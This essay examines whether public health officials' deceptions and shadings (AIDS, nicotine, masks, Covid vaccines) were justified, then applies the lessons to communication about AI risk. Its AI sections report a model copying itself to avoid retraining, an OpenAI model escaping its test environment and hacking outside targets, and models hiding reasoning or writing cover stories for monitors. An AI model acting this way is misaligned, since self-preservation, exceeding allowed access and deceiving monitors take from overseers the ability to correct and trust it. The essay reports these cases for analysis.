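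The CDC label's effect fell by three-quarters between June and September, but far fewer people were left to persuade by then. Among those who would otherwise have chosen another answer, the label won over the equivalent of 1 in 13 in June and 1 in 21 in September, a smaller proportional drop. The September advice was also stricter, and many people may already have known what the CDC was recommending. The researchers assigned the label at random, but not the month, so they can't isolate the effect of the CDC's reversal. Neither experiment measured trust directly.

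The label had about the same effect on Republicans as on Democrats in both months, although surveys showed a wide gap in trust between the parties. People who tell pollsters they distrust an agency may still give its advice some weight.

Fauci's influence also outlasted the argument about masks, at least for a while. In October 2020, three months after he had explained the early mask advice on NPR, the researchers asked 14,946 people how likely they would be to take a Covid vaccine. Mentioning that Fauci endorsed it raised the share who said they were likely to take it by 5.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between the parties. Trump's endorsement lowered the share by 9 points overall, mostly by putting off Democrats. In an April 2021 experiment, the average effect of Fauci's endorsement was negative, though this could have been chance. That experiment included only unvaccinated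 people, so the change does not show that the same people had turned against him.

Gretton and Mastroianni describe an earlier experiment of Gretton's in which reminders that Covid data and guidance had changed, including on masks, made experts seem less credible. The effect was smaller if people had first read that such changes are normal and a sign of scientific progress. This supports Ho and Huang's view that officials should explain that such advice is provisional. Such an explanation would not help an official who knew the first advice was wrong when giving it.

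### Lies meant for the listener's good

Psychologists have studied well-meant lies more directly, though mostly between individuals. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical*, pointed out that earlier experiments on deception had looked only at selfish lies, so people might have disliked the liars for being selfish rather than for lying. In their own experiments, participants often judged a lie to be moral if it was meant to help.

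*Prosocial Lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) showed in four experiments that a lie which benefits the person deceived can increase trust in the liar, though mostly trust in the liar's kindness. The last experiment used a new game, Rely-or-Verify, to measure whether people would take someone's word for something, and kind lies made them less willing to do so. Health agencies need people to trust their word more than their kindness, because a parent who thinks the CDC means well but slightly distorts its figures still cannot use those figures.

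Even the gain in perceived kindness may not carry over to public health. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies with 2,260 people that compared lies that help anybody with lies that depend on a guess about what the listener wants. A doctor who hides a grim prognosis, for example, is guessing that the patient would rather not know. People appreciated the first kind of lie but resented the second, even if it got them the result they wanted. They doubted that the liar meant well, and felt that the liar had taken a choice away from them and misjudged their preferences.

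A noble lie to a whole population is almost certain to be paternalistic in this sense, because no official can know what millions of listeners would choose. Parents, for example, would differ on whether to accept a tiny risk from the oral polio vaccine to protect other children. The mask advice is a different case because it was mainly for health workers' benefit, while these experiments concerned lies meant to help the person who heard them.

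Lupoli and colleagues found that liars who told people directly about their good intentions repaired some, but not all, of the damage their lies had done. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, saying "I only meant to help" afterwards did not improve the liar's moral standing. Fauci made this type of apology when he explained that the mixed message on masks was "well meant".

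In an older experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006), participants repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner with money. Trust recovered after a run of good behaviour if the partner had only behaved badly, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also lied, even when an apology and a promise to change accompanied the good behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that deception does lasting harm beyond that of the bad behaviour itself. But the lies were selfish, and the liar was a partner in a game rather than an institution with a long record.

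### How far the experiments reach

The vaccine experiments took minutes. Participants in Batteux and colleagues' study imagined the week between the announcement and the bad news, so they had no time to forget the announcement or hear what their friends thought of it. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeated admissions of uncertainty affect trust over time, although agencies in a long crisis have to make such admissions every week.

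The effect also looks too large to apply directly to a country. Suppose that 75% of people would trust an official who had admitted doubt. If trust is normally distributed, a drop of 0.34 standard deviations would leave about 63% trusting an official who had been overconfident, 12 points fewer. Yet confidence in the CDC barely moved in Annenberg's panel after the Provincetown outbreak. The laboratory figure is probably closer to an upper limit on the trust lost through a single overconfident claim than to the typical loss.

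An exposed lie could damage trust more, but none of the vaccine experiments included one. Participants who heard "60%" and then "40%" learned that the official had been wrong, but not whether the official had known the first figure was wrong. Batteux and colleagues suggest that some may have suspected the government of misleading them into getting vaccinated, but the study did not test this.

Researchers could easily test how dishonesty and overconfidence each affect trust. Three groups would hear about the same vaccine and then about the same disappointing result. The first would hear a firm estimate of 60%. The second would hear the same estimate and later learn that the official had privately expected less. The third would hear the honest range from the start. The difference in trust between the first two groups would show the effect of dishonesty alone, and the difference between the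 first and third would show the effect of overconfidence.

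## How the cases compare, and whether any message was justified

None of the six campaigns was a plain lie from start to finish. In three of them (AIDS, nicotine and masks), officials misled one group of people largely for the benefit of another.

| Case | Place on the scale | Motive | Could people check the claim? | How it came out | Evidence on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary fat | Honest error, then a simplification that lasted too long | Prevent heart disease | No, it took a trial of nearly 49,000 women | Researchers objected, and officials withdrew the advice in stages | Weak: short experiments on contradictory news |
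| AIDS | Misleading with true statements | Win money and sympathy for people with AIDS, and warn everyone else | Hardly, though infection figures were public | Critics objected within weeks, and officials' reasons appeared in the Wall Street Journal in 1996 | Almost none |
| Abstinence-only teaching | Exaggeration, mostly sincere | Delay sex | Partly, as they grew up | Congressional staff reviewed the curricula in 2004 | Weak: some students believed the lessons for years |
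| Nicotine | Omission, with at least one false statement | Protect teenagers and get smokers to quit altogether | No | Researchers complained over many years | Weak: surveys show mistaken beliefs, not lost trust |
| Masks | Exaggeration, partly strategic | Save masks for health workers | Partly | Fauci explained the shortage in June 2020 | Mixed: trust fell that summer, but politics explains much of it |
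| Covid vaccines | Shading, exaggeration and omission | Get more people vaccinated | Some claims, within months | Fauci told a newspaper, vaccinated people caught the virus, and reporters found unpublished data | Best of the six: confidence in the CDC barely moved |

All six cases became publicly known, but the messages closest to lying do not seem to have reduced trust the most. The AIDS advertisements were the most deliberately misleading of the six, and there is almost no sign that trust fell, though hardly anyone was measuring it.

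### Director's four conditions

Director thinks a government may lie to its citizens, but very rarely. He starts with lies between friends. Someone whose friend has cooked a bad meal may praise it if the truth would really hurt, the lie would do more good than harm, it would probably work, and changing the subject would not work as well. He sets a higher bar for governments, because a state has far more power over its citizens than a friend has and knows much less about what they want. Officials may lie only if they have good reason to be highly confident that:

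1. the public faces a very serious harm;
2. the lie would do enough good, after subtracting its costs;
3. the lie would prevent the harm;
4. the lie would work substantially better than any morally acceptable alternative.

A lie could meet all four of these minimum requirements and still be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether misleading people with true statements is as bad as lying. If it is, Director would apply the same conditions to it.

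*The Ethics of Democratic Deceit* (Edyvane, 2015) describes one deception that may have been justified. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, publicly supported nuclear deterrence, and he would have had to decide whether to retaliate if a Soviet strike had killed the prime minister. He later admitted that he would not have given the order. If he had said so at the time, the deterrent might have failed.

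Director tests the early mask advice on the assumption that officials knew masks worked. Fauci's private email makes that doubtful, so the test can show only whether such a lie would have been justified. The threat was serious enough. But officials would also have needed to know that telling the truth would lead people to buy up the masks, that hospitals would run short as a result, and that the long-term harm would be smaller than the benefit. Director argues that doctors can't make these predictions without economists and policy experts, and he knows of no such group that weighed the decision.

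The clearest reason the mask advice was unjustified is that officials had honest alternatives. They could have told the truth, asked people to make cloth masks, and stopped shops selling medical masks to the public until supplies recovered. A sales ban is coercive, but Director prefers brief, open coercion to a lie. He also suggests ordering factories to make more masks, but those would probably have come too late for March.

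The 1987 AIDS campaign is easier to justify. The epidemic was serious enough, and officials had fewer honest options because the television networks, the White House and Congress all stood in the way of franker messages. But the CDC could still have broadcast an honest general warning, though nobody knows whether that would have raised as much money or sympathy. The campaign fails mainly because nobody in 1987 could have confidently predicted how much money it would bring in or how little of it would reach the people most at risk.

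The AIDS case also shows a gap in the conditions, which cover harm to "the public" but not whether the people misled are the ones who benefit. The friend who hears that dinner was delicious is spared hurt feelings, whereas heterosexual viewers mostly got needless worry while other people got the help. Misleading people for someone else's benefit is harder to justify than misleading them for their own.

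Director expects nearly all public health lies to fail his test, partly because he thinks they lower trust and so compliance. The surveys and experiments give that reason only modest support, but he has others that don't depend on trust. A lie works badly unless many agencies repeat it, and they are unlikely to agree. Lying also sets a precedent for officials with worse motives, as he thinks the American response to influenza in 1918 showed. He thinks people should endorse only principles they would be comfortable seeing their ideological enemies use on them.

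He does accept one exception, for catastrophic harms, where officials may lie even if they are less confident that the lie will work. A 10% chance of preventing an extinction could justify a lie that the same chance of preventing a mild harm could not. The arithmetic is reasonable, but the exception loosens the rule where officials are most likely to be frightened and least likely to have good data.

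### John's argument against openness

Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He argues that people who believe a scientific body must think that scientific standards are good and that scientists generally make claims only when those standards are met. Climate sceptics, he says, usually accept the standards but doubt that climate scientists follow them.

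*Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) sets out how he applies this to each virtue. On sincerity, a spokesperson for a scientific panel should report the panel's consensus even if she privately disagrees with it. On openness, many people have an unrealistic picture of science, believing for example that good scientists are never stubborn, so they may reject sound findings if they see how scientists really work. On honesty, admitting uncertainty can make people sceptical or stop governments from acting.

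John illustrates this last point with a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, so that the townsfolk will come running. They are wrong about the number of wolves but correctly believe that the sheep are in danger. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He still thinks honesty should be the default, and he forbids "wishful speaking", a term Brown and de Barra apply to health claims that go beyond the evidence.

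His argument would excuse few of the six messages. The shepherd's shout leaves people right about what matters to them. The AIDS advertisements encouraged most viewers to overestimate their own risk, and the warning on smokeless tobacco left some smokers thinking it was as deadly as cigarettes. The claims about condoms in abstinence lessons were wishful speaking. Walensky's remark that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus" fits his argument best, because it exaggerated a real reduction in risk. But it went beyond the evidence, so it may count as wishful speaking too.

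Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, objects that well-leading cannot work if experts admit to it, and that it needs an audience that already trusts them. It is likely to do harm where people are suspicious, which is where health agencies most want help. He also points out that people usually rely on go-betweens, such as journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups, to judge experts. In the AIDS epidemic, the activist group ACT UP played this role for many people. Activists also challenged how researchers ran clinical trials, which may have improved the science.

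John's main example is "Climategate", the 2009 publication of emails between climate scientists. Some looked damning, including one that proposed keeping two papers out of an official report, but Moore says that on closer inspection they showed nothing like fraud. John takes this as showing that openness can cause unwarranted distrust. But the scientists had not chosen to publish the emails, and some of the messages were about avoiding requests for information. The episode is therefore better evidence of what happens when outsiders expose scientists' private work than when scientists explain it themselves.

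Figdor, a former journalist, finds an inconsistency in John's argument. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as mere means to some other end, but the shepherd does the same, since he wants the townsfolk to come running. The argument against wishful speaking therefore counts against the shepherd too. Figdor also thinks John takes it for granted that people put science ahead of its rivals. Now that people can easily turn to other sources, being open is one way for scientists to earn back that priority. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's view, arguing that expert authorities hold positions of public trust, which bring strong duties of openness and honesty.

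*Lying increases trust in science* (2025) supports part of John's diagnosis. It argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, so institutions would currently gain the most trust by lying. It proposes fixing this by teaching people that science is fallible. Bad news does not always lower trust, however, since people in Petersen and colleagues' vaccine experiment trusted health authorities more after reading it.

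Desmond (2023), in *The ethics of expert communication*, takes a position between John and his critics. Experts who advise the public have to choose what to stress, and being transparent does not settle how much detail to include. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told Congress he was 99% confident that the greenhouse effect was causing a long-term warming trend. Colleagues complained that he had not conveyed the uncertainty in the models, while Hansen thought he had described the research accurately. Desmond asks experts to weigh care for their audience against respect for it, and often to put respect first, because they can seldom predict the consequences well enough to justify doing otherwise. This guidance is useful for simplifications such as 5 A Day, but it does much less to justify choosing facts in order to create a false belief.

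### Whether citizens could agree to be deceived

Another way to justify a deception is to ask permission first. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok starts from a strong presumption against lies. According to Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, she sees the ordinary liar as a free rider who benefits from other people's honesty without contributing to it. Liars also find good reasons for their lies too easily, and the people they lie to rarely accept those reasons. She therefore asks whether a reasonable public would accept the justification if told of it, and recommends testing it on people with different outlooks. An official who shades a vaccine figure because of an opinion poll would have to be willing to defend that reason to the people polled.

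Bok adds that the public's elected representatives can authorise a practice of government deception in advance. Edyvane quotes her example of unmarked police cars. Bok requires open debate, actual agreement and every precaution against abuse, and it is not enough for an official to assume that people would agree.

*Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) describes a related proposal by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. A government could keep a secret only if the secrecy helps citizens debate the merits of a policy, and if citizens and their representatives can discuss whether it does. They would know that officials were withholding some things, and why, but not the details. Thompson admits that this fails when even a general discussion would spoil the policy, or when the harm would be irreversible by the time the secret came out.

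Edyvane doubts that consent can justify this kind of deception. It is unclear why a vote by representatives should be enough, and general permission to deceive people in an emergency would teach them to distrust the government in emergencies. This problem is especially serious for health messages. Drivers who know that some police cars are unmarked may slow down whenever they see an ordinary car, so that deception works better when the public knows about it. But if people had agreed that officials could understate the herd immunity threshold by ten points, they would take "70%" to mean 80%.

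Director makes the opposite objection, that requiring consent would forbid too much. If everyone had to agree, no public health lie would be permissible. If a majority were enough, a government that had lost its people's trust could not get permission even for a lie that would save them in a dire emergency. He blames such governments for losing trust but doesn't want that to stop them from helping. He adds that people sometimes lie to friends for the friends' own good without asking first.

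The example of the distrusted government is less persuasive than it looks, because people who would refuse to let their government lie are also unlikely to believe what it tells them. The lie would then probably fail Director's own requirement that it work. His suggestion that the law might require officials to admit a deception once an emergency is over seems more practical. This would not amount to consent, but officials would have to expect to defend every deception in public.

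### Sandman on how common shading is

All these arguments treat deception as an exception that needs a special reason. Sandman thinks it is the normal practice of health officials, who first decide what people should do and then what to tell them to get them to do it. In 1981 he was a volunteer with a state branch of the American Cancer Society, which was selling programmes to help employees stop smoking. The branch commissioned a study to show companies how much smokers cost them, but the study found that smokers saved companies money on pensions and health care because they died sooner after retiring. The branch suppressed the result and went on promising savings, although Sandman argued for dropping the claim.

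After more than 40 years of consulting, he also believes that corporate spokespeople are more honest than people who work for good causes, because companies feel less entitled to mislead and expect more trouble if they do. He compares health officials to parents, who can be trusted to tell a child what they think is best for the child to believe.

Sandman has seen much more of this from the inside than most critics, but his evidence consists of cases he remembers. Nobody has taken a random sample of health messages and compared them with what officials privately believed, so calling the practice "routine" is an informed impression. Some of his examples also depend on guesses about motive, such as his claim that the CDC meant its May 2021 mask advice partly to tempt unvaccinated people into getting vaccinated.

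He is franker than most about the weakness of his other claim, that shading the truth destroys trust. His health clients could point to lives their dishonesty had saved, while he had "scant evidence" that it was eroding trust. In 2021 he called his own case "empirically weak". A year later he thought Covid had given him "a lot of new ammunition", and he blamed the mask advice for a significant decline in trust. The surveys suggest the advice caused only a small part of that decline. *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (Impact Ethics, 2026) also goes further than the evidence when it claims that limiting openness to protect trust often reduces it.

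### A break-even calculation

The dispute between Sandman and his clients is about whether the gain from shading a message is larger than the expected loss. The loss comes only if people find out, so on outcomes alone shading pays when

gain now > chance of discovery × loss on later messages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 million adults. A candid message would persuade 60% of them to be vaccinated and a shaded one would persuade 62%, a gain of 200,000 vaccinations. If the public discovers the shading, each of the next five campaigns persuades 100,000 fewer people (1 percentage point), a total loss of 500,000. On average, the shaded message then gains more than it loses if the chance of discovery is below 200,000 ÷ 500,000, or 40%.

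| Fall in each later campaign if discovered (invented) | Total loss over five campaigns | Shading pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 100,000 | Any chance, even certainty |
| 1 point | 500,000 | 40% |
| 3 points | 1,500,000 | 13% |
| 10 points | 5,000,000 | 4% |

The answer depends mostly on the size of the loss, which nobody has measured for a health message that shaded the truth. The 10-point row is similar to the fall in vaccination in Pakistan's most Islamist districts after the CIA's ruse, which was a far worse deception. The surveys of trust in the CDC fit the upper rows better, but they measure trust rather than vaccinations.

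The chance of discovery is almost as uncertain. Sandman thinks health officials are less likely to be caught than companies, because few activists or investigative reporters are looking for their mistakes. Among his own examples, the polio denials mostly stayed hidden, but the dengue vaccine's risks came out. Health agencies now have many more hostile readers than the polio campaigners did, so their chance of being caught has probably risen. A secret with a 10% chance of coming out each year has a 41% chance of coming out within five years, which is just enough to make the invented example a loss.

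Officials are badly placed to estimate these numbers fairly. If the true chance of discovery in the example is 60%, the expected loss is 300,000 and shading results in 100,000 fewer vaccinations overall. An official who guesses 10% will expect a net gain of 150,000. Bok's point that liars find their own reasons convincing suggests that officials will usually err in favor of shading. Rosie (2022), in the blog post *On Noble Lies*, adds that a well-chosen lie could in theory beat the truth, but officials have many possible lies to choose from and little ability to predict which one would.

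The gain from shading the truth is also easy to overstate, because it should be measured against a good candid message, not against silence. In Petersen and colleagues' experiment, vague reassurance produced no extra support for the vaccine. If shading the truth gains nothing, it isn't worth even a small risk of discovery. This is probably the problem with the "70 to 75%" estimate for herd immunity, since nobody has shown that giving the lower estimate persuaded anyone.

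By the same calculation, the AIDS campaign has the strongest justification of the six. It may have helped raise a great deal of money, and it caused almost no measured loss of trust. But the calculation leaves out viewers' interest in knowing their own risk. Even if the campaign did more good than harm, its planners could not have known that it would, so it still fails Director's test.

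## What the health cases imply for talking about AI risk

People who speak to the public about AI risk can be tempted, as health officials were, to say what they think will get the right response instead of what they believe. The gravest warning is about what researchers call existential risk, the possibility that AI systems could become more capable than people and escape human control, perhaps causing human extinction. Some researchers think this is likely and others think the risk is negligible, so critics accuse some speakers of exaggerating the danger and others of playing it down.

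### Four accusations

One accusation is that researchers worried about AI play down the danger to seem reasonable. The best-documented example is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction but advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They expect concern about those subjects to create demand for laws that would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

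In a less clear case from 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, how much risk human-like AI posed. Matheny said he did not know, then recommended standards, audits and controls on computing power. One critic found this evasive, believing Matheny was privately much more worried. But the critic was guessing at Matheny's beliefs, and "I don't know" can be an honest answer.

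Campaigners are accused of the opposite, overstating the risk. In an experiment reported in late 2024, researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they would retrain it to behave worse, and in some runs it tried to copy itself elsewhere. An anonymous account on X told its followers that they might be dead soon and that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights (the files that make up the model). The post left out that the researchers had set up the situation. One of the researchers objected, though a defender of the account pointed out that the post had nearly quoted that researcher's own words. The post misled with true statements, much like the AIDS advertisement that did not mention that the minister's son was gay.

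AI companies have a motive to reassure the public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) cites a poll in which only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several AI chief executives privately feared a "ban AI" movement. In December 2026 Anthropic and its rival OpenAI announced that weaknesses their models had found in internet encryption were no immediate threat, but withheld the details outsiders would need to check that claim.

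Critics also accuse companies of issuing warnings for publicity. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that AI could wipe out many white-collar jobs. Such a warning also suggests to investors that the technology is immensely powerful and that only a few companies can build it safely. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said on a call that the warnings were "part fundraising". Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy, told Axios that some executives describe the concern as genuine.

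A company that warns about AI in general is also warning people about its own product, so fear is an odd way to sell it. By contrast, cigarette companies wanted a warning on smokeless tobacco because it competed with cigarettes, and Thomas Edison had animals electrocuted in public to frighten people away from a rival's alternating current.

Only Trippenbach and colleagues have put both their beliefs and their strategy in writing. In the other cases, critics infer what the speakers believed, as they did with the Surgeon General's tweet about masks.

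### Whether hiding a belief is lying

In 2023 Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They said that many of the researchers, investors and politicians they had talked to about halting AI development privately thought a saner world would already have stopped. In public these people endorsed milder measures, especially "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable.

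Leahy and his co-author argued that people who hide a belief, when listeners will predictably end up believing something false, have lied, whatever their motive. If many people hide their support for a halt, everyone concludes that it is a fringe view. Politicians then have little reason to consider it, and anyone who does call for a halt suffers more for doing so. Opponents had used this against the two of them by presenting scaling policies as the moderate position. They wanted people to state their beliefs publicly and accept the short-term personal consequences, because each person who does so makes it easier for the next. A follow-up essay allowed for exceptions, such as lying to a murderer who asks where a friend is.

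Other researchers raised several good objections in their replies. Some said they didn't hold the belief at all. One thought that scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them and companies carried them out well. Someone who believes that isn't hiding anything by endorsing them. Another objection was to the definition of lying. A person who never mentions taking iron supplements lets everyone assume that they don't, but nobody would call this a lie, because nobody expects to be told.

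Other researchers treated the danger of AI and the remedy for it as separate questions. By then the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One researcher agreed with the statement but thought a general pause was bad policy, and so had no reason to call for one. This researcher argued that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that the risk was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. The argument is plausible, but the researcher gave no evidence for it.

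Another defence came from political experience. Many people who advise governments on AI worry most about losing control of it, but they stress the danger that someone will use it to design a bioweapon. They believe in that danger too, and expect legislators to take it more seriously. They fear they would lose their credibility if they talked about "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

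On the definition used for the health cases, these advisers are not lying, but they are shading strategically if they want legislators to think that bioweapons are their main concern. Under the working test for omissions, a legislator voting on a narrow bioweapons law could sensibly ignore an adviser's views on extinction, but one deciding whether to regulate AI development at all would want to know them. Leahy's charge is therefore fair only to advisers who keep quiet when legislators are making that broader decision. Nobody has measured how many people it fits, since his evidence came from private conversations.

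### The case for talking about extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for bluntness in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published on the book's website, Soares rejects the advice to talk about job losses or bioterrorists instead.

Soares argues that people are good at spotting dishonesty. When someone argues about an issue they privately consider secondary, their case won't quite add up, and listeners will decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something. He also thinks the indirect approach is unnecessary. At one dinner, guests concerned about AI raised the threat of terrorists using it, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about AI that improves itself until it can wipe people out. Soares adds that measures against deepfakes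 or bioterrorism would not stop companies from building superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar issues to superintelligence.

His claims about honesty and about officials rest on his own experience, and officials who agree to dinner with people concerned about AI are probably more receptive than most. His point about measures is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how listeners judge the speaker. In the AIDS case, a general warning may have helped raise money, but much of that money went to people unlikely to have the virus. A campaign about jobs might likewise win laws about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such a campaign to lead to broader controls on AI, but they have not shown that it would.

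Soares can be frank and still be wrong, and most AI researchers are far less certain than the book's title suggests. If he is wrong, he could mislead people despite his candour, much as the nutritionists who sincerely overrated the case against fat did.

### How many false alarms a disaster justifies

Speakers also hold back because they fear being accused of crying wolf. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that this fear is mostly a mistake. The boy in the fable lied about wolves, but people now use the phrase for anyone who sincerely raises an alarm about something that turns out fine. She thinks this discourages people from warning of real but unlikely dangers.

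She compares the harm of a missed wolf with the harm of a false alarm. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 in 100, and he could reasonably be wrong up to 99 times for every wolf. Someone who warns only when disaster is likely will fail to warn of many disasters.

This omits how each false alarm affects the response to the next alarm. The table shows how many villagers would still come if a fixed share of them stopped coming after each false alarm (the shares are invented).

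| Share who give up after each false alarm | Still coming after 10 | After 50 | After 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Under 1% |

If 2% of the villagers stop coming after each false alarm, the harm goes beyond the wasted trip. If a wolf is certain to come later, and the share of the flock saved equals the share of villagers who come, each false alarm also loses 2% of the flock, which is as bad as two more wasted trips. The boy should now shout only if the chance of a wolf is above about 3%, which allows 33 false alarms per wolf instead of 99. Grace is still right that an honest lookout will often be wrong, but the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how quickly listeners lose patience, and nobody has measured that for AI.

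The villagers also have to weigh the trips they waste on false alarms. A villager who thinks the flock is worth only ten wasted trips has reason to come only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%, so he and the boy will disagree about every warning between the boy's threshold and 10%. The gap is smaller for extinction, since everyone would lose, but people still disagree about how much they would give up by slowing AI down.

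Grace proposes recording people's predictions and scoring them, so that someone who said "5%" is not disgraced when nothing happens. This requires predictions that can be scored, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster. That may be honest, but it leaves the public no way to check his prediction until it is too late to act.

One writer who shares AI researchers' worries asked publicly for examples of specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. People often cite OpenAI's delay in releasing its early model GPT-2 as a false alarm, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. The writer did find groups that had proposed strict rules for models no more powerful than some already in use. A rule proposed as a precaution is not a prediction, but the public may remember it as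 one. Successful precautions can also look like false alarms. Programmers spent years fixing the date bug that threatened computers in 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that there had been no problem.

In 2023 another sympathetic writer worried that warnings made that year would look silly by 2028, just as the real danger approached. Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would feel misled. So far the reply has held up better, since AI systems have become far more powerful and some have caused serious incidents.

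### Experiments on AI-risk messages

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm even if it is sincere. The editors of *Nature* called it "fearmongering" in 2023 and wanted attention on the risks AI already poses, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 American and British adults, who saw five headlines about extinction, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

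People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant difference, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

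The experiments show that five headlines don't crowd out a person's other worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects the agendas of governments and funders, which is where many critics think the distraction happens.

Which arguments persuade people is less clear. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test with about 570 participants across four polls. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments (one of them a control), and then estimated it again. In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while saying they found the argument compelling. The argument from expert opinion did worst, although people who worry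 about AI often use it.

The messaging firm Engagious had similar results in focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants reacted continuously to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. But the firm also changed other parts of the script and used focus groups rather than a randomized comparison, so the incident may not fully explain the difference.

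In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to compare subjects rather than arguments. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The method only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The survey also did not test how people would react if they learned that a campaigner who talked about jobs was mainly worried about extinction, which is the risk Soares warns about.

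Longer discussion may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people before and after a Harvard event where Soares presented the book's argument and answered questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

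| How much people already knew about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The participants chose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and the study had no comparison group. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. After about an hour, newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is not obviously an improvement when researchers themselves disagree on the question.

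These studies measure concern or willingness to act, but not whether people trust the speaker afterwards or what happens when they learn that the speaker held something back.

### What staff told Axios in November 2026

The gap between what AI insiders say in private and in public became news on 24 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some thought training should stop.

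Mills quotes replies from both companies, and neither company disputes that its staff have these doubts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

In September Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) had publicly quoted an essay by Amodei saying that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The general warning was therefore already public, so this was not simply a case of companies reassuring the public while their staff panicked. Anonymous staff supplied the details about how the models behaved and how many colleagues had lost confidence. People deciding how much to rely on these companies would want those details, just as people deciding on a booster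 wanted the figures the CDC had not published.

Private statements, such as Fauci's email about masks, are often better evidence of what people believe than public ones. But the people who talk to a reporter are not a random sample of staff, and Mills gives no figure for how many employees share these views. A company could settle the question by surveying its staff anonymously and publishing the results.

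### The encryption findings the companies withheld

The next month Anthropic and OpenAI faced a different problem, because publishing what they knew could have helped attackers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of confusing announcements. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on new encryption standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters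 could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

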